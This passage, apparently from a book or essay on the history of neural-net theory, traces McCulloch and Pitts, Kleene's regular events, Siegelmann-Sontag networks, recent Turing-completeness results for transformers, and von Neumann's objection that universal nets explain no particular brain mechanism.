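In October 1948 McCulloch wrote to a colleague that the 1943 paper "shows that such nets can compute any computable number", but in the passage Piccinini quotes he mentioned neither the tape nor the missing proof. In a discussion at the Hixon Symposium, a meeting on brain and behaviour held the same year, he said that he and Pitts had been "treating the brain as a Turing machine", and that very simple assumptions were enough to show that a nervous system can compute any computable number. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Idan Segev wrote in 2000 that McCulloch and Pitts had proved networks of their units "capable of universal computation". Piccinini points out that McCulloch and Pitts had proved nothing about what their nets compute, and had said that nets without a tape compute less than Turing machines.

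McCulloch's version is true if it covers only a limited number of digits, but then it has nothing to do with computability. For any computable number, some net without a tape produces the first million digits. The same is true of every other number, because a long enough chain of neurons can store a million digits and emit them in order.

Sources also conflict over whether McCulloch and Pitts knew Turing's paper when they wrote theirs. Lettvin, in *Warren and Walter*, a memoir of his two friends, recalled that neither did. He believed that Pitts first learned of it in 1944, on joining Wiener at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But the text printed in December 1943 refers to "a Turing machine" and to Turing's definition of computability, so at least one of them must have known of Turing's result, though the text does not show how closely either had studied it. Lettvin's error is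 partly excusable, since Turing's paper is not among the three works in the list of references. Elsewhere in the memoir, Lettvin gave 1943 as the year Pitts joined Wiener, and he admitted that he had not understood his friends' paper at the time, although he helped to draw its figures.

### Kleene starts again

The American logician Stephen Kleene, whose name McCulloch and Pitts had attached to the wrong definition, spent August 1951 on the question they had left open. He was working for RAND, a research organisation that served the US Air Force. In *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (Kleene, 1951), he asked what kinds of events a net can signal by firing a particular neuron. The memorandum was published in 1956.

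Kleene called the 1943 paper fundamental but found its treatment of nets with circles obscure. He also found an apparent counterexample to one of McCulloch and Pitts's formulas. In one small net, the output neuron fires only if two particular neurons were both firing at the start. As Kleene understood the formula, it should never be necessary to know about more than one such neuron. This discouraged him from trying to decipher the rest, and he worked out his own theory.

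Kleene used "event" to mean any property of the input up to the present. Some events, such as "the input neuron fired twice in the last three steps", concern only a fixed stretch of time. With *k* input neurons and a stretch of *l* steps, there are 2^(*kl*) possible histories, and any set of these histories is an event. One input neuron and three steps give 8 histories and 256 events. A net without circles can signal any event of this kind two steps later, by firing or, in some cases, by staying silent.

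Such a net forgets everything outside its stretch of time. Kleene illustrated this with Solomon Grundy, from the nursery rhyme, who burns his hand on a stove on Monday. If his memory consists only of chains of delay neurons, one set of neurons makes him avoid the stove on Tuesday and a partly different set does so on Wednesday. For something that happened when he was ten to affect him at sixty, he needs a chain of more than a trillion neurons, many times the number in a human brain. Once he has lived longer than his chains can cover, he forgets another day from the beginning of his life with each new day. A single neuron that excites itself, forming a circle, can hold a memory without such a chain.

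A net's behaviour can also depend on its state at the first moment. Kleene imagined naval robots meant to leave ship whenever they have smelled no rat for three hours and then see land. Three moments after engineers connect the batteries, while the ships are still in harbour, all the robots jump overboard, because their nets respond the same way to having no past as to three hours without a rat. Kleene therefore specified the state of every neuron at step 1.

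### Regular languages and a net for odd and even

Kleene's answer was that nets can signal exactly the events he called regular. In modern terms, a history of inputs is a string of symbols, and an event is a set of strings, called a language. A regular language is one that can be built from individual symbols with three operations:

- Choice: *a* ∪ *b* stands for either *a* or *b*.
- Sequence: *ab* stands for *a* followed by *b*.
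- Repetition: *a*\* stands for any number of *a*'s, including none.

The expression (*ab*)\* covers the empty string, *ab*, *abab*, *ababab* and so on. Programmers still use this notation, now called regular expressions, to search text.

A net that tracks whether an odd or even number of impulses has arrived is a good example, because it has to take account of the whole past. It needs one input neuron, A, and two inner neurons, X and Y, both silent at the start:

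*X*(*t*) = *A*(*t*−1) AND NOT *X*(*t*−1) AND NOT *Y*(*t*−1)

*Y*(*t*) = [*X*(*t*−1) OR *Y*(*t*−1)] AND NOT *A*(*t*−1)

When X or Y fires, the number of impulses so far is odd. X starts the firing when an impulse arrives and the count was even. Y continues it while no impulses arrive, and the next impulse stops it. In the following run, impulses arrive at steps 1, 3, 4 and 6.

| Neuron | Step 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
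|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (input) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Impulses before this step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

These two neurons would still be right after a billion impulses, since they never need to know how many there were.

Kleene proved that some net, with a suitable starting state, can signal any regular event. He also proved the converse, that every event a net can signal is regular, by following the states a net passes through. Let *a* stand for a step with an impulse and *b* for a step without one. The net above starts in the even state, and any history that ends in the odd state returns to even zero or more times before leaving it for good. Each return takes either a single *b*, or an *a*, any number of *b*'s and another *a*. The final departure takes one *a*, followed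 by any number of *b*'s. The complete set of these histories is therefore (*b* ∪ *ab*\**a*)\**ab*\*. In a larger net, one picks a state and divides the history at each visit to it. The stretches between visits avoid that state, so they involve one fewer state, and the procedure can be repeated until no states remain.

Kleene stated this proof for any finite automaton, whether or not its parts are neurons. The automaton can have any fixed number of parts, each with any fixed number of states and following any rule. He concluded that formal neurons can produce any behaviour that another such automaton can. The result covers the synapses in McCulloch and Pitts's theorem about learning, which permanently gain the power to excite, because a neuron with *r* of them is a part with 2^(*r*+1) states. Kleene thus proved a kind of universality for nets without a tape, but only among devices that also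 lack a tape.

### Why a net cannot match *a*'s with *b*'s

Suppose a net has to signal whether a run of *a*'s is followed by equally many *b*'s, however long the run. A net of *n* neurons has 2ⁿ possible states, so among runs of 1 to 2ⁿ + 1 *a*'s, two of different lengths, *i* and *j*, must leave it in the same state. If *i* *b*'s then follow, the net goes through the same states in both cases and gives the same answer, but the right answer is yes after *i* *a*'s and no after *j*. So no finite net can do this for runs of every length, although a larger net can handle longer runs.

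Kleene used a different example, an input neuron that fires only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After the impulse at step *s*², there should be 2*s* silent steps before the next. A net with fewer than 2*s* states must repeat a state during that silence. With no new input, it then repeats the same cycle of states forever and cannot detect that an impulse is overdue. Kleene showed that this event and all regular events are primitive recursive. The definition that McCulloch and Pitts listed by mistake is therefore too narrow for nets with a tape and too broad for nets without one.

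In practice the limit on counting is very high. A net of 300 neurons can have 2³⁰⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and nobody will live long enough to exhaust them by counting *a*'s. People must lose count for some other reason. Noam Chomsky later based an argument about grammar on the same limit, and his argument also concerns sentences of unlimited length.

Kleene noted that for a lifetime of fixed length, a large enough net without circles can account for any behaviour, so the question of what nets can do becomes trivial. Although he knew that no organism lives forever, he treated organisms as immortal to ask how a small mechanism can produce complex behaviour over a long life. Rabin and Scott, who developed the theory of finite automata further, argued that the finite model comes closer to the idea of a physical machine. They added that very few of the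 functions that require a full Turing machine come up in applications.

### Storing the tape outside the net or in its numbers

One way to overcome the limit is to restore the tape. Kleene wrote that a Turing machine is not a finite automaton because, although it uses only finitely many squares at any time, nobody can set a bound on their number in advance. He suggested treating the machine as a finite automaton that stores information in its surroundings and fetches it later. A person doing long multiplication on paper does the same.

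In the 1990s the computer scientists Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag found a way to put the tape inside a recurrent network. Their units can take any value between 0 and 1, not just the two extremes. The symbols on one side of the Turing machine's reading position become the digits of a fraction in base 4, nearest symbol first, with the digit 1 standing for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. The symbols 1, 0, 1, for example, become:

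3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64

The nearest symbol is 1 exactly when the fraction is at least 3/4, so a unit with a threshold can read it. Multiplying the fraction by 4 and subtracting 3 removes that 1 and leaves 7/16, which encodes the remaining symbols, 0 then 1. To add a symbol in front, the network divides the fraction by 4 and adds 1/4 for a 0 or 3/4 for a 1. A second fraction holds the symbols on the other side, and the machine moves by taking a symbol off one fraction and adding it to the other. In this way, a fixed number of units can simulate a universal Turing machine.

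Every stored symbol takes two more binary digits of precision, so a unit with sixteen digits holds eight symbols. A small disturbance wipes out the most distant ones first. If the precision has any fixed limit, the network is a finite automaton again. The construction also drops McCulloch and Pitts's first assumption, that a neuron's activity is all-or-none. Siegelmann and Sontag later showed that if connection strengths can be arbitrary real numbers, such networks can compute more than any Turing machine, because the infinitely many digits of a single strength can encode answers that no Turing machine could compute. No known physical quantity can store or supply infinitely many digits.

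### Transformers that write out their steps

The same question arises for the transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. A transformer reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces the next token. It has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass resembles a net without circles. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that almost all known results about transformers that answer immediately place them within TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of threshold units can solve in a fixed number of layers.

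A transformer can compute much more when it writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Each token it produces becomes part of its next input, and the text can serve as what *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) calls a "dynamic computational tape". In 2021, Jorge Pérez and colleagues published an early proof that transformers can simulate any Turing machine. Like Siegelmann and Sontag's proof, it relied on numbers of arbitrary precision. It also assumed hardmax attention, in which only the token or tokens with the highest score receive any weight. Real models use softmax attention, which gives every token some weight.

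*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) traces how researchers reduced the precision needed in later proofs until it no longer had to grow with the computation. They also shortened the context window, the stretch of text the transformer can consult at once. At first it had to be as long as the whole computation, but now it only has to be as long as the memory the simulated machine uses.

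In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) used a transformer to simulate a Post machine, a finite automaton with a queue, which can do whatever a Turing machine can. The context window acts as the queue, and each token records a symbol and the machine's state. At every step, attention fetches the symbol from the oldest token in the window and the state from the newest. The next part of the network looks up the corresponding rule and writes a new token, and the oldest token drops out of the window. The construction needs only one layer and a fixed number of parameters of fixed precision. To simulate a Turing machine that runs for *t* steps and uses *s* squares of tape, it needs a window proportional to *s* and writes a number of tokens proportional to *t* × *s*.

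The construction assumes hardmax attention, though, and its position code still has to change for longer problems. The transformer uses this code to find the oldest token, and the code depends on the length of the window. Li and Wang give a formula for adjusting it while everything else stays the same.

Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, used a transformer closer to real models, with softmax attention and rounded numbers. It is built for a maximum number of steps, and its depth and width grow with the logarithm of that maximum. They calculate that a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. If the transformer regularly replaces its notes with a summary, its size depends on the memory required, not the running time.

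Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, object that many such proofs supply a different transformer for each length of input, while people use a single one. They prove that a single fixed transformer of finite precision cannot do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, even with a chain of thought. Rounding makes the position codes repeat, and very small attention weights become zero. Unlimited precision does not fully solve the problem. In a transformer with *L* layers, changing one token in a text of *n* tokens, other than the last, alters the output by at most

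*C* (ln *n*)^(*L*−1) / *n*

where *C* is a constant for that transformer. This shrinks towards zero as the text grows, but one changed digit can still change the answer to a sum. Qiao and colleagues then add an external memory and simple tools, and show that for every Turing machine there is an agent of this kind that does the same work.

| Result | Attention | Precision | What grows with the problem | Simulates any Turing machine? |
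|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Wang | hardmax | fixed | context window and position codes | yes |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | softmax | grows extremely slowly | context, depth and width | yes, up to a chosen limit on time or memory |
| Qiao and colleagues, one transformer | softmax | fixed | only the text | no |
| Qiao and colleagues, agent | softmax | fixed | external memory | yes |

The results for a single transformer seem to conflict because they use different definitions of "the same transformer". Li and Wang allow new position codes for a longer window, while Qiao and colleagues allow no changes. The state-counting argument explains why something has to grow. With 100,000 different tokens and a window of one million, there are 10^5,000,000 possible full windows. If the transformer always writes the token it rates highest and has no other memory, it is a finite automaton. It must then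 fail at matching *a*'s with *b*'s if the run is long enough, as a net of formal neurons without a tape does.

### Does the brain justify Turing's definition?

McCulloch and Pitts thought their result was of interest as "a psychological justification" of Turing's definition. They wrote that any number an organism can compute "is computable by these definitions, and conversely". In effect, they proposed an argument for the Church-Turing thesis based on the nervous system. An organism computes using a net of neurons, perhaps with something to write on, and such a net can compute only what a Turing machine can.

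The second half of this argument is correct, but it follows almost immediately from how McCulloch and Pitts defined a formal neuron. Anything with finitely many separate states that change by a fixed rule is equivalent to the rule table of a Turing machine. Turing had assumed that a person who calculates has only finitely many states of mind. McCulloch and Pitts replaced states of mind with states of neurons, which would have been independent support if physiologists had shown that brains work that way. But the model only assumed that neurons share a common time step, and it left out the continuous changes in real neurons.

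Kleene pointed to breathing as a case where this matters. People can control their breathing deliberately through nerve impulses, but most of the time the brain adjusts it to the level of carbon dioxide in the blood, a continuous quantity. He thought digital processes could probably approximate such controls, and left open whether brains also need continuous or random processes. Siegelmann and Sontag's networks show that the answer could matter in principle, since continuous quantities of unlimited precision would let a brain compute things that Turing machines cannot. Brains seem very unlikely to have such precision, for physical reasons such as noise, which the 1943 paper does not discuss.

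The argument is therefore not strictly circular, but it adds little to Turing's. It becomes circular if someone then cites the Church-Turing thesis as evidence that the brain is a computing net. According to Piccinini, this became common after 1943, and a thesis about what people can calculate by following definite procedures turned into one about the powers and limits of brains. He finds it ironic that McCulloch and Pitts simplified neurons so that they could describe them as Turing machines, and that others then took the description as evidence that brains compute. In a later essay, *The Computational Theory of Cognition*, he still argues that brains compute, but on other grounds, and leaves open whether they do so digitally.

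The words "and conversely" are harder to defend because they imply that organisms can compute every computable number, which would take unlimited paper and time. By McCulloch and Pitts's own account, the brain alone cannot do this, because nets without a tape cannot compute all of these numbers.

### Some net, or this one?

A class of nets is universal if, for every computable function, some net in the class computes it. Most of the nets may still be useless. The odd-and-even net belongs to the class that becomes universal when its nets have a tape, but connecting those two neurons to a tape would not enable them to multiply. Von Neumann's later summary, that a suitable net can realise any behaviour one can describe completely, also means only that some net exists for each such behaviour.

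A universal machine is a stronger case because a single device can compute every computable function. Li and Wang note that their construction yields a transformer that can do this if its prompt describes the right Turing machine. But they chose its parameters by hand for that purpose, whereas an actual language model gets its parameters from training, and the proof does not show that training would produce anything similar.

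Experiments are needed to find out whether a network can learn what some network of its kind can do. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure on Sudoku puzzles. Models that periodically summarised their notes reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept all their notes failed once the text grew too long. Making the failing models larger helped, which fits the new theory. Moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, although older proofs imply that it should help. Even the new theory is too optimistic about finite automata. It guarantees that for any regular language and any maximum length, some transformer can recognise the language up to that length without writing out steps, but transformers are hard to train on such tasks.

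## Von Neumann's objection: a model that can do anything explains nothing in particular

Proving that some net can do a task doesn't show which net a brain uses for it. Von Neumann, who admired the 1943 paper, saw this problem early. In March 1946 he and Lorente de Nó opened the first Macy conference with talks on computers and neurophysiology respectively. McCulloch chaired all ten of these conferences between 1946 and 1953, at which mathematicians and engineers discussed feedback with biologists, psychiatrists and social scientists. On 29 November 1946 von Neumann wrote to Wiener that their whole approach to the brain had been troubling him for most of the year.

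### The letter to Wiener

He had kept quiet until then because he had no alternative to offer. Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, quotes long extracts from the letter and reports that von Neumann consulted Pitts before sending it.

Von Neumann first questioned the choice of subject. He and his friends wanted to understand automata in general, meaning machines and organisms that run themselves, but they had started with the human brain, probably the hardest example they could have picked.

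Von Neumann's central complaint was that, once the great contribution of Turing, Pitts and McCulloch had been absorbed, the situation was "rather worse than better than before". They had shown that a suitable mechanism, even one made only of neurons, can do anything that can be exactly specified, and that a single mechanism can be universal. But if neurons can be arranged to do anything, he argued, we can learn nothing about the details of an organism's neural mechanism from what the organism does, unless someone also examines the cells. He admitted that "nothing" was a little unfair, but he still thought the general results sent researchers back to "microwork and cytology", the study of single cells, where they "might have remained in the first place".

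Von Neumann was also pessimistic about studying the cells themselves. He compared using the methods of neurology to understand the brain to trying to understand the ENIAC with no instrument smaller than about two feet across, and no way to intervene "more delicate than playing with a fire hose" or dropping cobblestones into the circuit. This criticism applied to McCulloch's own experiments at Yale, since a patch of strychnine on the cortex excites many thousands of neurons at once.

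Studying an animal with a smaller nervous system, such as an ant, would not help much. Von Neumann thought the nervous system was partly digital, because of its impulses, and partly continuous, because of the hormones and other chemicals in the blood. An ant has fewer neurons, but its chemistry is harder to study, its typical malfunctions are less well known, and it cannot tell an experimenter anything.

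Von Neumann concluded, "I feel that we have to turn to simpler systems", meaning systems simpler than a cell. He was suspicious of any theory that takes cells as its basic, undefined units, as McCulloch and Pitts had done, because a cell can reproduce and some cells live as complete organisms. He compared the cell to a standard component in a mature technology, which is the product of long development. An outsider learns more from an earlier stage, before anyone had designed that component.

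Von Neumann therefore proposed studying viruses, particularly bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. He wanted to understand one as an engineer understands a machine from a detailed drawing, by "finding out where every individual nut and bolt is located". He guessed that a locomotive has tens of thousands of parts, and thought complexity of this order was "not necessarily beyond human endurance".

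Von Neumann's proposal to study viruses is weaker than his complaint. He believed that viruses have the decisive traits of any living thing because they find their way towards food and use it. But a bacteriophage does not eat. It drifts until it meets a bacterium, then uses the bacterium's machinery to reproduce. It also has no nervous system, so a complete account of one would explain nothing about how a brain recognises a face. Von Neumann had objected that ants are inarticulate, and this objection applies even more to viruses. He would presumably reply that nobody needs to ask a system questions if every part of it is known. That is a good reason to prefer viruses for studying how living things are organised, and above all how they reproduce, which is what he then worked on.

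Lamm, in *Theoreticians as Professional Outsiders*, cites the letter from McCulloch's papers, so McCulloch probably read it at some point.

### The argument in steps

Von Neumann's complaint can be set out as follows:

1. For any behaviour that someone can describe exactly, some net of neurons produces it.
2. Many nets with different wiring produce the same behaviour.
3. Therefore, an organism's behaviour does not reveal which net the organism has.
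4. To explain how a brain does something is to identify the mechanism it uses.
5. Therefore, the general theory and the observed behaviour together do not explain how a brain does anything. Someone has to examine the cells.

McCulloch and Pitts had conceded in 1943 that a net's behavior does not determine its structure. This would be true even if nets of neurons could do very little, as long as different nets could produce the same behavior.

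The universality of nets of formal neurons also prevents us from learning about the brain's mechanism from what people can do. If such nets could not do arithmetic, the fact that people can would show that their brains contain something other than formal neurons. But the nets can produce any behaviour that someone can specify exactly, so observing such behaviour neither counts against the theory nor supports it.

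Universal machines pose a difficulty for von Neumann's remedy too, because their parts and connections stay the same while the task changes with the description on the tape. If a brain works at all like this, a drawing of every nut and bolt will not reveal what it is doing unless the drawing also shows what is in its memory.

### Damaging two equivalent nets

The two nets described earlier for exclusive OR ("A or B, but not both", where A and B are the inputs) show how much the third statement rules out.

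In one, the split net, the output neuron fires if either the A AND NOT B neuron or the B AND NOT A neuron fires. In the other, the veto net, the output neuron fires if the A OR B neuron fires, unless the A AND B neuron inhibits it.

The nets respond identically when intact but differently when damaged. The next table shows how the output neuron responds after one neuron is removed. With no input, it stays silent in every case.

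| Net | Neuron removed | A alone | B alone | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | none | fires | fires | silent |
| Split | A AND NOT B | silent | fires | silent |
| Split | B AND NOT A | fires | silent | silent |
| Split | output | silent | silent | silent |
| Veto | A OR B | silent | silent | silent |
| Veto | A AND B | fires | fires | fires |
| Veto | output | silent | silent | silent |

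If the damaged net responds to A but no longer to B, it must be the split net. If it starts to respond to A and B together, it must be the veto net. If it stops responding altogether, that is only weak evidence for the veto net, because this happens after two of the three possible removals in the veto net and one of the three in the split net. It also doesn't show which neuron is missing, because in the veto net losing the A OR B neuron has the same effect as losing the output neuron.

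Von Neumann knew that breakdowns are informative. One of his reasons for not studying ants was that less is known about their malfunctions. So by "functioning" he must have meant mainly what an undamaged organism does, and in that sense his claim is true for these two nets.

Removing neurons distinguishes these two candidates, but not all the others. If every neuron in either net had a duplicate with the same connections, and a response from either output neuron counted, removing any single neuron would change nothing. A brain that tolerates the loss of a few cells might be built this way, and then experimental damage would be too slight, as well as too imprecise, to reveal its wiring.

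### What limits on size, speed and error rule out

Despite this argument, behaviour may still be evidence about mechanism, because real brains have limited neurons and time, and the theorems about nets set no limit on either. These limits matter in a larger version of the same task.

Take sixteen inputs and an output neuron that must fire if an odd number of them fired together. It is convenient here to define a threshold as von Neumann did in 1948, as the number of excitatory impulses a neuron needs, so that one synapse per connection is enough. Three quite different nets can do the job:

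- The list net has one neuron for each of the 32,768 patterns with an odd number of active inputs. The output neuron fires if any of them does.
- The tree net combines the inputs in pairs using exclusive-OR nets, then combines the eight results in pairs, and so on through four layers.
- The counting net has sixteen neurons that detect "at least one active input", "at least two" and so on up to sixteen. Eight more neurons detect exactly one, exactly three and the other odd numbers. For example, the neuron for "exactly three" fires for "at least three" AND NOT "at least four".

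| Net | Neurons | Synapses | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | 32,769 | 557,056 | 2 |
| Tree | 45 | 90 | 8 |
| Counting | 25 | 280 | 3 |

Someone who knows that the animal has only a thousand neurons for this task can exclude the list net. If the response comes within five synaptic delays, they can also exclude the tree net. If instead there is room for only 200 synapses, the tree net is the only one of the three that fits.

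The list net has an advantage in reliability, however. If one of its 32,768 pattern neurons dies, it gives a wrong answer for only one of the 65,536 patterns. In the tree net, losing any neuron causes wrong answers for at least a quarter of all patterns. So an animal that has to survive damage may need a net that looks wasteful.

The human optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either active or silent, they can form 2^1,000,000 patterns, a number with more than 300,000 digits. McCulloch and Pitts had proved that one can always add a neuron that responds to exactly one pattern, but no brain could solve its problems by adding a neuron for every pattern.

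Once there are limits on the net, we can therefore learn something about it from an organism's behaviour, but not enough to identify it. Each of the fifteen exclusive-OR nets in the tree can be either a split net or a veto net, so at least 2¹⁵ different trees have the same behaviour and the same number of neurons, synapses and steps. Von Neumann's conclusion that someone must look at the cells still holds, but his claim that behaviour reveals nothing about the net holds only if nets can be any size.

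### Whatever can be put into words

Von Neumann returned to the subject on 20 September 1948 at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena. *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* divides the study of an organism into two parts: how its elements work, and how they combine into a whole. Von Neumann said a mathematician will want to skip the first part by using the axiomatic method, which means treating each neuron as a black box that responds to definite stimuli in a definite way, and asking what can be built from such boxes. He warned that this is not a very effective way to find out whether the assumptions about the boxes are true, which is a matter for physiology.

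Von Neumann called McCulloch and Pitts's theorems probably the most significant result of the axiomatic method so far. People had often claimed that the nervous system does things that no ordinary mechanism could do, and had tried to name examples. He said the theorems had put an end to this, because a suitable finite net can realise whatever "can be completely and unambiguously put into words". He thought the converse obvious, since anyone can describe a net by listing its connections.

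As stated, the claim is false. "Fire if the run of *a*'s was followed by exactly as many *b*'s" is a complete and unambiguous description, but no finite net without a tape can do this for runs of every length. Kleene's analysis came three years later, but McCulloch and Pitts had already pointed out the need for a tape. Later in the same lecture, von Neumann described Turing's machine as a finite device that interacts with an unlimited tape, so he knew the distinction but didn't apply it here.

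The claim can be repaired by giving the net a tape or by considering only inputs up to some maximum length, as Kleene did for a lifetime of fixed length. With such a limit, a large enough net always exists. The limit does little to weaken von Neumann's argument, which was about imitating the behaviour of actual organisms, but it makes the size of the net crucial.

Von Neumann said the theorem leaves two problems open. One is whether a net that produces a given behaviour would fit inside the organism. He called this the ultimate problem of nerve physiology and put it aside for the moment. The other is whether every existing kind of behaviour can be put into words.

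Von Neumann's example was seeing a triangle. One can easily describe how an organism might recognise triangles with straight sides, but the description grows as one adds triangles with curved sides, triangles with incomplete outlines and triangles that consist only of shading, and its boundaries may never become definite. Recognising triangles is only a small part of recognising that two shapes are alike, which is a tiny part of what he called visual analogy. Nobody could say whether a full description of visual analogy would take thousands of volumes or millions. He suggested that the simplest way to define it might be to describe the connections of the visual part of the brain.

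This reverses the usual relation between a theory and the thing it describes. "An odd number of inputs fired" is much shorter than a list of the 45 neurons in the tree net and their connections, but rules with such short descriptions are rare. A rule for sixteen inputs has to specify a response to each of 65,536 patterns, so a rule with no regularity takes 65,536 binary digits to write down. Because there are far fewer short texts than rules, fewer than one rule in 500 has a description in any given code that is even ten digits shorter than the full list of responses.

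Most conceivable behaviours therefore have no short description, but this doesn't show that vision is one of them. Von Neumann suggested only that it might be, and that nobody could rule this out. A list of a network's connections is itself a description in words, so a verbal description never has to be much longer than that list. He doubted that it could be shorter. Engineers later got computers to recognise objects in photographs by training large networks on examples, after decades of limited success with written rules. That fits his guess, although it doesn't prove that no compact description exists.

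If von Neumann was right, someone with the complete wiring of the visual brain would have the best available account of what it does but might still not understand it.

### Attack or appreciation?

Malapi-Nelson describes the lecture as a "gloves-off attack" on the McCulloch-Pitts model and a continuation of the letter to Wiener. In his reading, von Neumann valued the model for building computers but thought it could not explain how any nervous system works. Malapi-Nelson sees the suggestion about the visual brain as a radical change of strategy, from modelling a complex organ by its behaviour to describing its structure.

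After the lecture, the physiologist Ralph Gerard asked whether there was a catch in the phrase about putting things into words. Von Neumann answered that in ten or twenty years people could perhaps describe all the outwardly visible functions of the nervous system. They could then use McCulloch and Pitts's results to draw a fictitious network that performs them all. But he suspected that this network would be much larger than the real nervous system, and possibly too large to fit into the physical universe. "What then?" he asked. "Haven't we lost the true problem in the process?"

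Yet in the same answer he said that McCulloch and Pitts had overcome the first phase of the problem, which was to find any equivalent network. He said that much of the unease about explaining the nervous system belonged to this phase, and that this part of it should now be considered removed. The next phase was to find a network that would fit in a human brain, run on the energy the body supplies, and be set up under the control of human genes. This sounds more like a statement of what the theorem proves and what remains to be done than an attack.

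His question had also changed since the 1946 letter, in which he complained that the general theory gives no clue to the details of a mechanism. In 1948 he said the problem was how the nervous system does everything it can do, in its full complexity, rather than how it does any one thing. He also asked how it avoids fatal malfunctions for decades. The reason for the shift is fairly clear. A net for one task is easy to invent, and a thousand people could invent a thousand different ones, but perhaps few designs would do everything at once within the limits of a human body. The limits he added in 1948 therefore partly answer his own objection.

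Von Neumann did not reject the axiomatic method either. After discussing visual analogy, he said he still believed that understanding the nervous system required a new, essentially logical theory. In the same lecture he defended treating the neuron as an all-or-none organ. He expected that logic would have to move toward neurology more than the reverse.

McCulloch spoke first in the discussion. He envied von Neumann for having a blueprint of his machines and knowing what they were for. A psychiatrist, he said, is like someone faced with an enemy's machine, knowing only that it is producing wrong answers. He also agreed about the theory's limits. "None of the theories tell you how a particular operation is carried out", he said, adding that one needs the wiring diagram for that.

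McCulloch presented this partly as an achievement, though Malapi-Nelson calls it a hard confession. McCulloch said that he had taught neuroanatomy, yet until the last year or two he had not been in a position to ask an anatomist for the exact detail of any structure, because he had no physiological reason to want it, but "now we are beginning to need it." He thought psychiatry first needed some theory, correct or not, so that researchers could ask a question that has an answer, even if the answer was that they had been entirely wrong. A general theory can thus be useful without explaining anything in particular, if it helps people decide which details to look for. Whether this one did so depends on what McCulloch and Pitts managed to find with it.

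Lamm calls such models "how-possibly" models, which show how something could happen without showing that it does happen that way. McCulloch made a similar point in a December 1947 letter to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. He wanted a theory "so general that the creations of God and men must exemplify it", and acknowledged that such a theory could not determine which mechanisms exist in human beings.

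Memory is an example of how a McCulloch-Pitts net could have the right function but the wrong mechanism. Lorente de Nó objected at the symposium that he could remember what von Neumann had said, but that a McCulloch-Pitts automaton could do so only by keeping some change going continuously, which is not how our nervous system works. Von Neumann agreed. He replied that one can build a memory out of switches, but that it is not very efficient and there are strong indications that nature doesn't do it. Both men had reasons from outside the theory for thinking the mechanism could be wrong.

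In his own talk at the symposium, McCulloch said that vacuum tubes work a thousand times as fast as neurons, so ten million of them could match the brain's ten billion cells, but that it would take Niagara Falls to power them and the Niagara River to cool them. He was exaggerating. By von Neumann's figures, the ENIAC had about 20,000 tubes and used 150 kilowatts, or 7.5 watts per tube. At that rate, ten million tubes would need 75 megawatts, which a modest power station can supply. But a human brain runs on roughly ten or twenty watts, so a machine that matched its number of operations would still use millions of times as much power.

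Von Neumann soon tried to get a more specific result from the brain's limited size. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* of the Macy conferences, the sixth meeting opened in March 1949 with a message from him, since he could not attend. He had calculated that the brain has too few neurons and connections to account for what people can do, and concluded that other mechanisms must contribute, such as the chemical structure inside the neuron. This pleased the physiologists. McCulloch defended his and Pitts's model, and the debate ended when Pitts showed that the calculation was invalid.

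The reasoning had the right form, even though the numbers were wrong. If people could do more than ten billion switches can, their neurons would have to be more than switches, and we would have learned something about mechanism from behaviour. Such an argument needs a reliable measure of what people can do and a proof that no net below a certain size can do it, and both are hard to get. The theorems of 1943 show that a net for a task exists, but not how small it can be.

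The neurophysiologist John Eccles, reviewing the symposium volume in 1954, saw von Neumann as belonging to the same camp as the modellers he was supposed to be attacking. Eccles thought that "superficial analogies with automata" were more likely to impede his subject than to help it, and he dismissed von Neumann's account of reproducing machines as a caricature. Von Neumann's lecture supports a reading of him as partly a critic of the modellers and partly an ally. He accepted the theorem (in too strong a form) and said plainly that it does not explain the brain, but he thought that the subject could not have reached its real problem without it.

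### Delbrück at the Macy conference

Von Neumann also tried to interest the Macy group in his alternative. At the third conference, in March 1947, he pressed the group to invite Max Delbrück, whose work he had mentioned in the letter to Wiener. Delbrück was a theoretical physicist turned biologist. The National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993) credit him with a preeminent role in reviving research on bacteriophages, so he was an obvious person to ask about an organism small enough to understand completely.

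Delbrück missed the fourth conference but came to the fifth, in the spring of 1948, and the organisers expected him to become a regular member. The anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson had devoted the first day to language. On the second day, according to the American Society for Cybernetics, Wiener spoke about order and chaos, Pitts about a mathematical model of the pecking order among chickens, and the anthropologist Dorothy Lee about the concept of "I" in language. Delbrück never came back, and years later he told the historian Steve Heims that the meeting had been "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane".

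He attended only one meeting, its programme had little to do with his work, and he gave his opinion long afterwards. His verdict is therefore a poor basis for judging the whole enterprise, though it is sometimes used that way. It is not evidence about the McCulloch-Pitts model or about whether viruses were a good place to start. It does suggest that the group had done little with von Neumann's proposal, since a year and a half after von Neumann urged Wiener to study an organism in complete detail, the man best qualified to do so sat through two days on other subjects. Malapi-Nelson suspects that the episode sharpened von Neumann's criticism at the Hixon Symposium a few months later, but he offers no direct evidence, and most of the criticism was already in the letter.

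### The brain's own language

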